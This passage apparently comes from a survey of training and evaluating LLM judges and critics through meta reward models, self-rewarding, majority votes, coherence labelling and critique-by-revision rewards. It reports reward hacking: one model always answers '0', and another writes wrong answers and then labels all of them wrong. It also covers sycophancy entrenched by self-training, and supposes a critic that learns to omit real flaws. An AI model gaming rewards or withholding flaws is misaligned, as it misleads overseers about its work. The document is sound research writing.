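A second evaluator can also check judgements after the judge has finished training. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to check DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge of general questions. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria for a question, critiques the answers, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The researchers sampled up to 32 judgements and added up the scores for each answer.

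The second evaluator is a meta reward model, which reads a judgement and outputs one number. It was trained on judgements that counted as right if the judge's scores picked out the answer that the reference labels marked as best, and wrong otherwise. When the judge is used, the system keeps the half of the judgements that the meta reward model rates highest and adds up only their scores.

Suppose that DeepSeek-GRM judges the train question four times:

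| Judgement | Score for A | Score for B | Kept by the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | No |

B wins by 28 to 24 on all four judgements, but A wins by 15 to 11 on the two that the meta reward model keeps.

Across four sets of benchmark results, a single sampled judgement scored 67.9% on average. Adding up 32 judgements raised this to 71.0%, and filtering them first with the meta reward model raised it to 72.8%. With filtering, eight judgements gave 72.0%. Using the meta reward model to pick the top-rated judgement out of 32 gave 71.5%, so it worked better for filtering judgements than for choosing a single one.

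This arrangement avoids some of the risks in DeepSeekMath-V2. The judge never trains on the meta reward model's scores, so it can't learn to exploit them. The meta reward model needs only reference verdicts, so no expert has to score reasons. But it learns whatever predicts a right verdict, which may not be sound reasoning.

The meta reward model may partly be judging the answers, since it reads them along with the judgement. Liu and colleagues also trained a classic reward model from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B. It scored 66.7% on the correctness half of PPE, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4% with 32 judgements and 63.2% when the meta reward model filtered them. The meta reward model could therefore have raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by favouring judgements that agreed with its own view of the answers, without being any better at recognising sound reasons.

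## Rewards from the model's own judgement or from agreement

The methods in the earlier sections all get reference verdicts from outside the judge, for example from experts, answer keys or a deliberately altered question. Some developers instead have a model grade its own judgements, or treat a verdict as correct because several samples or several models agree on it. This brings back the circularity of relying on models to check models' judgements, which the other methods try to avoid. These methods can still work, because a single output often understates what a model can do, but they have trouble correcting mistakes that the model makes every time.

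### One model as writer, judge and meta-judge

In a method called Self-Rewarding, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on its best- and worst-scoring answers. This trains the model to answer, but not to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a project at Meta, added a third role in which the same model compares its own judgements. Each round has four steps:

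1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every answer 11 times on a five-point scale, and the average becomes the answer's score. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a DPO pair. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers choose the shortest of the high-scoring answers and the longest of the low-scoring ones.
3. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The model, now acting as meta-judge, compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decides which one applies the scale more accurately.
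4. A program converts these comparisons into a rating for each judgement. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a DPO pair that trains the judge.

The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. A judgement rated εₘ should beat one rated εₙ with probability σ(εₘ − εₙ), the same formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for answers. To offset position bias, a win counts for less in the position that wins more often. If the judgement shown first wins 70% of the time, a win for the judgement shown first counts 0.3 and a win for the one shown second counts 0.7.

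Eleven judgements give up to 110 comparisons, so an occasional error by the meta-judge has little effect on the ratings. But if the meta-judge consistently prefers the wrong kind of judgement, the ratings will reflect that preference.

The method also had some human help, because before the first round the researchers fine-tuned their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to judge answers that people had ranked.

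### How much Meta-Rewarding helped

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% before any training to 39.4% after four rounds. The researchers also ran Self-Rewarding from the same fine-tuned model, with the same kind of length control but no judge training:

| Stage | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
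|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human rankings | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

So most of the improvement came without judge training. The final four-point lead is uncertain, because it was only 0.6 points after the third round and the two methods used different length-control settings in the fourth.

There is little evidence that the judge got much better. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had compared, the untrained model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time, counting ties as half. Agreement was 55.1% after the two rounds that included judge training and 57.4% at the end. Self-Rewarding ended at 53.0%, so the judge training may have prevented some decline. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

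### How the meta-judge drifted

At the start, when two judgements gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63.0% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 97.7% of the time. Its position bias also grew, with the measured preference for the judgement shown first rising from 43.9% to 68.1% overall, and from 47.8% to 87.8% for judgements with equal scores.

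This affected the judge, whose average score on a fixed set of prompts rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. If the meta-judge prefers the more generous of two judgements, DPO makes generous judgements more likely. Because the judge and the meta-judge are the same model, this training can also change what the meta-judge prefers in the next round.

Generous scoring is a problem because the scale stops at 5. Adding half a point to every score would otherwise leave the ranking of answers unchanged, but once most answers score close to 5, the judge can't separate good answers from very good ones. The judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers.

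In Meta-Rewarding, the researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and trained only the answers in the last two. They attribute this mainly to the meta-judge's position bias. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used one model to check another's judgements, but experts had scored some of those judgements. Once the rounds began in Meta-Rewarding, no outside signal could show whether the meta-judge was getting worse.

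### Majority votes as a reward

Agreement among a model's own samples is a simpler signal. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer, so the model can learn from its own majority answer. This should keep helping as long as the majority answer is better than a single sample.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows mathematically that, on a single question, this reward pushes a model towards always giving the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer is right.

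Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers many times. It is right 90% of the time on 70 of the pairs and only 20% of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 69%. If training teaches it to give its majority verdict every time, it will be right on all of the first 70 pairs and wrong on all of the other 30, for an accuracy of 70%. Training raises accuracy by one point but also makes the judge completely consistent on the 30 pairs it gets wrong. Before training, its verdicts on those pairs varied, which a user could have taken as a sign that they were unreliable.

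Real training can do better than this because what a model learns on one question changes its answers to others. Wilson and colleagues (discussed in the second section) looked at 76 mathematics problems on which the majority answer was wrong. The combined update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. They also cite an earlier project in which voting raised the accuracy of a mathematics model's majority answer from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

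These gains often don't last. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several models for longer with majority voting, and all but one eventually got worse or failed in some other way. The exception was a model specialised in mathematics, working on mathematics problems.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes one such failure. Its model learned to write "0" as the final answer, even after correct working, because giving the same answer every time earns the full reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum while accuracy fell almost to zero. A judge could earn the full reward in the same way by always choosing Answer A. Putting both orders of each pair into the vote would expose this bias, but not a bias toward longer answers.

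*Co-rewarding* made training more stable by checking agreement across rephrased versions of a question. Other safeguards leave out questions with a weak majority, or are triggered when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out in their survey that the reward in such methods still comes from the model's own answers.

### Agreement between different models

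Different models should repeat each other's mistakes less often than one model repeats its own. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly errors were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the models always fail on the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and still 0.47 for models from different developers.

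Liu also tested agreement as a training signal. A policy wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The policy then trained on up to two solutions per problem whose final answer matched a target. The target was the policy's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points:

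| Target | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 7B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, rewarding the small policy for matching the consensus of other models gave most of the benefit of using the true answers, while rewarding it for matching its own majority answer gave much less. But two of the three other models were mathematics specialists with 7 billion parameters, so part of the benefit may have come from their greater skill. With the larger policy, the consensus of other models no longer had an advantage over the policy's own majority answer on MATH-500.

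Each figure comes from a single training run. On GSM8K, the larger policy improved more with consensus than with true answers, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. These runs trained policies to solve problems, so they are only indirect evidence about training judges.

### Why shared errors defeat agreement

Agreement between models is good evidence that an answer is correct when wrong answers tend to differ. If three models attempt a problem with a numerical answer and make unrelated mistakes, they will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Agreement is weaker evidence in pairwise judging, where there is only one wrong verdict, so any two judges that are wrong about a pair agree.

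Liu gives a formula for how often all *M* models agree on one wrong answer:

P = sᴹ × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the common wrong answer. For a pairwise verdict, *s* is 1. For models that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

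| Case | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdicts, unrelated errors | 0.8% | 0.00005% |
| Pairwise verdicts, correlation 0.47 | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Open answers, correlation 0.47, *s* = 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.006% |

With correlated errors, adding more judges helps surprisingly little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same in practice. All nine of its judge models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

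9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

Choosing more accurate models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make errors that are more alike. Two of the models, from different companies with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

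In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

Some shared errors come from shared conventions. On one chemistry question in Liu's tests, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity in different units. The models' agreement could not have revealed which unit the question's author wanted.

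### Labels that fit together

A third kind of agreement is between labels on different items. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. For a set of labelled items D, the score is

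U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A. α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the search can end with the same label on every item, which is easy to predict but useless.

The search begins by labeling a few items at random, typically eight. At each step, the program picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. The program keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. It can also relabel earlier items, which limits the damage from bad initial labels.

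One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Logic requires one true claim in each pair but doesn't determine which. The labeling "false, true, false, true" is most predictable to the model because it has learned from human writing what "harmless" means.

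So the method uses outside information, although nobody labels the items. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this point theoretically. It treats coherence as a way to keep a model's behaviour close to what it learned in pretraining, and describes the full training process as semi-supervised.

On three tasks, Llama models trained on ICM labels did about as well as those trained on the available human or reference labels:

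| Task | Human or reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

(Figures are test accuracies. In the last row, the human training labels came from one person per item, while the test labels came from a vote among four people.)

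The researchers then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers and trained a reward model on them, starting from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used this reward model to train a chat assistant, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is the most impressive result in this section, but the scores came from another Anthropic reward model rather than from people.

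When the researchers tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, the one with 5,000 human labels did better on average. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult sections, where it scored 66% and most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) similarly used ICM to label 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on them, and had that model label the rest of the data. The final reward model was right on 71.3 to 75.4% of moral judgements, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

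### Coherent labels for the wrong question

ICM can find only concepts that stand out to the pretrained model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The model had no way to know this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A worse problem arises when the model finds a different concept from the one developers wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods, including an alternative to ICM that uses less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy. One test used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the model was prompted to judge accuracy.

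Labels based on political leaning can be as coherent as labels based on truth, so a high coherence score doesn't distinguish them. A judge trained for coherence might likewise learn to recognise confident or polite answers, and its labels would still be coherent. Performance also fell when the data included questions with no objective answer, or when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as when developers look for rare malicious code. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only sometimes.

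### When consistency entrenches a fault

If a model has a consistent fault, training it to agree with itself could make the fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, had each model label new examples using a consistency method, and retrained it on those labels. They compared seven methods, including a form of Self-Rewarding in which the model scores its own responses.

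| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow training, such as risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

(The figures cover the five methods that generate labels.)

In the sycophancy test, a user might claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Self-Rewarding raised the sycophancy rate by 6.0 percentage points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy and reward hacking differ in how stable they are. Sycophantic replies nearly all follow the same pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks.

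In a control experiment, a model trained on its own single most likely outputs, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking still tended to fall, but sycophancy barely changed, so scoring or selecting outputs seems to have made sycophancy worse. Selection by a separate reward model had the same effect, so the problem isn't unique to self-agreement.

It is unclear how large the danger is for ordinary models, because the researchers had made these models sycophantic on purpose and used language models for many of the evaluations. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but stayed about the same in versions that had already been through standard training from human feedback. This suggests that it is better to correct known biases before training a model on its own judgements, since they may be harder to remove afterwards.

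### What agreement can establish

When one judge gives the same verdict many times, the verdict is probably not a random slip. When different models agree, it is probably not a quirk of one model. How likely the verdict is to be correct depends on the subject. Liu had four models from different developers answer several sets of questions, and checked the cases in which all four agreed:

| Questions | Share with unanimous answers | Accuracy of unanimous answers |
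|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Unanimous answers would make good reference verdicts on MATH-500, but three in ten would be wrong on MMLU-Pro. Developers can't learn this error rate from the agreement itself, but Liu estimates that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough to measure it for a given subject. In a small test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, so high confidence doesn't show that a shared answer is right either.

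Disagreement between judges is easier to interpret than agreement. If two judges choose different answers and only one answer is better, at least one judge is wrong, so that pair is worth having an expert review. Experts also need to check a sample of the unanimous cases, because errors that all the judges share don't show up as disagreements.

Where a formal check is possible, agreement doesn't have to determine which answer is accepted. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a vote to propose an answer and a proof to decide whether to accept it, so it can reject an answer even when every sample agrees on it.

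## Rewarding a critique by the correction it produces

Developers can also score a critique without having people read it. They give it to a model, let the model revise its answer, and reward the critic if the revision is better. The critique therefore has to help the model to earn a reward, whereas the people who compared CriticGPT's critiques directly could prefer one that only seemed useful.

### How the reward works

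Suppose a program fails its tests. A model, called the solver here, reads a critique of the program and writes 10 revisions of the program, six of which pass. The critique's reward is the success rate of these revisions, 6/10 = 0.6. When the solver writes 10 revisions without a critique, two pass, so the critique raised the success rate by 0.4.

Using 0.4 instead of 0.6 as the reward doesn't change training with GRPO, because subtracting the same 0.2 from the reward of every critique of a program leaves the advantages unchanged. The success rate without a critique is needed only to find out whether a critic helps.

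Rewarding a critique by how often its revisions succeed is unreliable when there are few revisions. Suppose one critique raises the success rate from 20% to 60% and another leaves it at 20%. With one revision per critique, the useful critique gets the higher reward only 48% of the time, and the two tie 44% of the time. With 10 revisions each, the useful critique gets the higher reward 96% of the time, but training takes much more compute.

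### Critics of computer code

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The critic and the solver both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the researchers trained only the critic further. They first used SFT on critiques that a model had written after seeing the test results. They then used GRPO on programming problems, where the critic did not see the results. Each critique led to one revision, and the critic received a reward of 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 otherwise.

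These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one revision:

| Critic | Problems solved (%) | Wrong made right (%) | Right made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After SFT | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| After GRPO (CTRL) | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

About two thirds of the gain from GRPO came from breaking fewer correct programs during revision. The trained critic scored 11.76%, the same as an untrained critic that could read the test results. After five rounds of critique and revision, the solver reached 16.24%, about double the score of its first attempt.

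The critic also helped a stronger solver, raising GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, the critic trained with CTRL raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4%, but the untrained critic raised it to 35.4%.

### Why the verdict needs its own reward

A critic has to decide whether an answer needs fixing as well as how to fix it. Rewarding the critic for the revision is a poor way to teach it when an answer needs fixing. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards on school mathematics problems. One rewarded a correct revision, and another rewarded the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. Both made the critic too conservative, so it tended to leave wrong answers alone. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but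 only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. It made the critic too aggressive, and the solver changed more right answers into wrong ones.

To fix this, they trained the critic on verdicts first, then rewarded it for correct revisions while keeping a smaller reward for the verdict. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a solver with 7 billion parameters scored 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method, and 58.4% with their critic. Their critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the CTRL-trained critic.

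A critic can also give accurate verdicts without helping the solver much. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) used SFT to train a critic built on Qwen2.5-14B. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet revising with its critiques raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often identified where an error was but gave no usable advice.

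RefCritic therefore rewards both skills:

R = V + λ × S.

V is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. With λ = 1, correctly rejecting an answer earns 1.625 if five of the eight revisions are correct, while correctly approving one earns 1. This favours rejection in doubtful cases. If the critic expects 60% of revisions to be correct, rejecting has the higher expected reward once the answer has more than a 38% chance of being wrong.

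Sampling revisions is expensive, so Tang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300. They also tried using the verdict reward throughout:

| Training of the Qwen2.5-14B critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (first attempt) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward, first stage | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
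| Verdict reward, both stages | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

(Figures are the solver's accuracy in per cent.)

Adding the revision reward raised scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points over further training on the verdict reward alone. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward, partly because the solver revises only the answers that the critic rejects. With a stronger starting model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two scores.

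### Noise in critique rewards

A revision reward can also help distinguish sound critiques from lucky guesses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, because a critique that identifies the real error should lead to more correct revisions than a lucky guess.

In their project, one model learns both to solve mathematics problems and to critique its own solutions. A right verdict earns 0.7. If the revision is correct, the critique earns a further 0.7 if it called the original answer wrong, or 0.1 if it called it correct. The researchers used one revision per critique to save compute, which gives these totals:

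| Original answer | Critic's verdict | Reward if the revision is right | Reward if the revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a false alarm still earns 0.7 if the solver ignores it and keeps its right answer, which is almost as much as the critic earns for correctly approving the answer. Despite this weakness, adding the revision reward improved both solving and critiquing on a set of 500 competition problems. RefCritic avoids the weakness by rewarding revisions only when the original answer was wrong.

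Yang and colleagues also found reward hacking when they trained a model only on critiques of its own new answers. The model learned to write wrong answers, which is easy, and then label every answer wrong. Also rewarding the model for solving problems removed this shortcut.

### Preferences between revised answers

Tests and answer keys don't exist for conversation or summaries. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a language model compare each revision with the original answer instead. Their method, RCO, works as follows:

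1. A critic writes four critiques of an answer.
2. The solver writes five revisions for each critique.
3. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the original in both orders. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
4. The average of these 10 results is the critique's utility, *U*.

Training starts from the same balance between reward and closeness to a reference model as DPO. It adjusts the critic so that, for every critique *c*,

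log[p_θ(c)/p(c)] + log Z ≈ U(c)/β,

where p_θ is the critic in training, p is its starting version, and the researchers estimate Z from the four critiques. DPO would use only the fact that one critique is better than another. RCO also uses the size of the difference, so a critique with a utility of 0.9 is pushed much further from one with 0.1 than from one with 0.8.

For comparison, the researchers had the same judge compare pairs of critiques directly and trained another critic on those preferences with DPO. They tested critics built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five solvers:

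| Feedback to the solver | Revision preferred to original | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no revision | – | 17.1 | 42.1 | 35.8 |
| Revision without a critique | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| Trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 39.0 |
| RCO | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 | 41.1 |

(GPT-4 gave the preferences in the first column, counting ties as half. The others show accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems.)

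The accuracy figures are the more convincing evidence because they don't depend on a model's preferences. In a human evaluation of 200 cases, people preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on direct preferences by 38% to 29.5%, with the rest tied. The margin was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. So critiques that people like about equally can differ in how much they help.

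### Would the solver have improved anyway?

In RCO's tests, GPT-4 usually preferred the revision even when the solver had received no critique. When the critique came from an untrained Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the revision slightly less often, 70.8% of the time. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the critique helped.

This matters most for capable solvers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often models fixed flaws that researchers had put into answers. The rate rose from 86.3% without feedback to 95.6% with it for a large model, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one.

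*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the content of a critique matters. Qwen3-8B revised the same pieces of writing with different feedback, and an automatic evaluator scored the results. Scores rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a critique meant for a different piece, and 2.78 with a critique of the piece itself. About a third of the improvement would therefore have happened without a critique, but the rest depended on advice about that particular text.

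Kim and colleagues trained this critic with a reward called TAIScore. A judge reads the original, the critique and the revision, and checks whether the critique found a real weakness, the solver followed it, and the intended aspect improved. A critic rewarded only for better revisions raised scores by 2.11 points, and one rewarded only for good-looking critiques raised them by 1.90. TAIScore probably helps by making the reward less noisy. Each critique led to only one revision, so without it a lucky improvement could earn full credit.

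Generating another answer may also be a better use of compute than generating a critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that selecting the best of several direct revisions appeared to work better than selecting the best of several critiques. But more recently, Xi and colleagues found that, with a trained critic, a given number of rounds of answering, critiquing and revising beat majority voting among three times as many answers.

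### Leaked answers and unused advice

The easiest way for a critic to get a correct revision is to state the answer. In the train example, the critique "the answer is 3 hours 25 minutes" could lead to 10 correct revisions out of 10 without explaining that an hour has 60 minutes. A critic that does this is acting as a second solver and can help only with questions it can answer itself.

Tang and colleagues filtered their initial training data to remove critiques that risked giving away solutions. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) instead penalises leaks during training, for a model that rewrites questions to help a solver. A separate model measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewrite, and the reward falls if predictability rises too much. Developers could apply the same test to critiques, although a good critique will also make the right answer somewhat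 easier to predict.

Conversely, a solver may not use a correct critique. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to correct their answers even when given good feedback. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the difficulty of the reasoning, but didn't find the cause. A correct critique that the solver doesn't use earns no more reward than a useless one, so a critic may learn to leave out real flaws that its solver can't fix, even though a human reader would want to know about them.

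A critique's reward therefore depends on the solver as well as the critique. Kim and colleagues found that larger solvers followed the same critiques more faithfully and improved more. They also trained three critics, each with a different solver, and used each critic to create training data for Qwen3-8B. Data from the critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's writing score by 3.6 points, while data from the critic trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it by 2.3.

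### Weak critics and stronger solvers

If a critic can help a solver that is better at the task, people might be able to guide models whose work they can't fully judge. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, critique answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. In a similar test on 60 AIME problems, a critic that scored 40.0% on its own raised a stronger solver's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for these gains, because the critic often doesn't know the answer.

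However, the experiments had no condition in which the strong model revised without a critique. Jin and colleagues did test what happened when they reused a single critique for 16 answers to the same question, counting the question as solved if any of the 16 revisions was right:

| Feedback | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
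| One critique that had fixed a wrong answer | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| One critique chosen at random | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| One critique that had spoiled a right answer | 83.3 | 88.0 |

(The researchers used critiques that had fixed or spoiled an answer where they could find one.)

On IFEval, even the critiques chosen for doing harm produced about 10 of the 13 points gained, so most of the improvement probably came from revising the answer, whatever the critique said. On the science questions, the choice of critique mattered much more, and harmful critiques removed the whole gain. But these questions are multiple-choice, so the best critiques may simply have named the right option.

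Jin and colleagues then trained the strong models to answer as they would after reading a good critique. They kept a critique only if the revision was correct and a separate check found the critique relevant and useful, because a correct revision can also follow a vague critique. IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Filtering the critiques requires knowing which revisions are correct, so these results don't yet show how to train on questions that nobody can check.

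### Who judges the revision?

Rewarding the correction means evaluating the revised answer instead of the critique. Premise 3 still holds, but the revised answer can be much easier to evaluate. CTRL runs the revised program, and RefCritic compares the revised answer with an answer key. In both cases the chain of evaluators ends at a program, and nobody has to label critiques.

When a language model judges the revisions, as in RCO, a critic can still earn rewards by recommending whatever the judge overrates, such as greater length. Yu and colleagues tried several judges. The least accurate one produced the worst critic, but the others, including the critic's own starting model, gave similar results. This is only partly reassuring, since another language model, GPT-4, scored the final revisions.

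For writing, Kim and colleagues also had three readers compare texts by two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on revisions guided by the TAIScore critic and the other on revisions guided by a much larger untrained critic. At least two of the three preferred the first version's text on 35 of 50 prompts and the second's on seven. This is better evidence than a model's score, but it requires the human comparisons that the method was meant to avoid.

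## Testing trained judges in use and on questions without an answer key

Most evidence that a trained judge works comes from benchmarks, which are themselves meta-evaluators. A benchmark compares the judge's verdicts with labels, so errors in the labels become errors in the score. As in training, random label errors still leave the better judge ahead, but systematic errors, such as favoring longer answers, can let a judge with the same bias outscore a more accurate one.

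Even with perfect labels, a benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers from models that were not trained to please it. A policy in training keeps writing new answers, and the algorithm reinforces those the judge scores highest, so a very rare mistake by the judge can matter a great deal. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that earns it an undeserved top score. A test set of 738 answers would probably contain no such answer, but a training run that samples a million would contain about 100. GRPO gives its largest advantage to a single high score in a group of low ones, so the policy would quickly learn to write more such answers.

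### Training policies on the verdicts of trained judges

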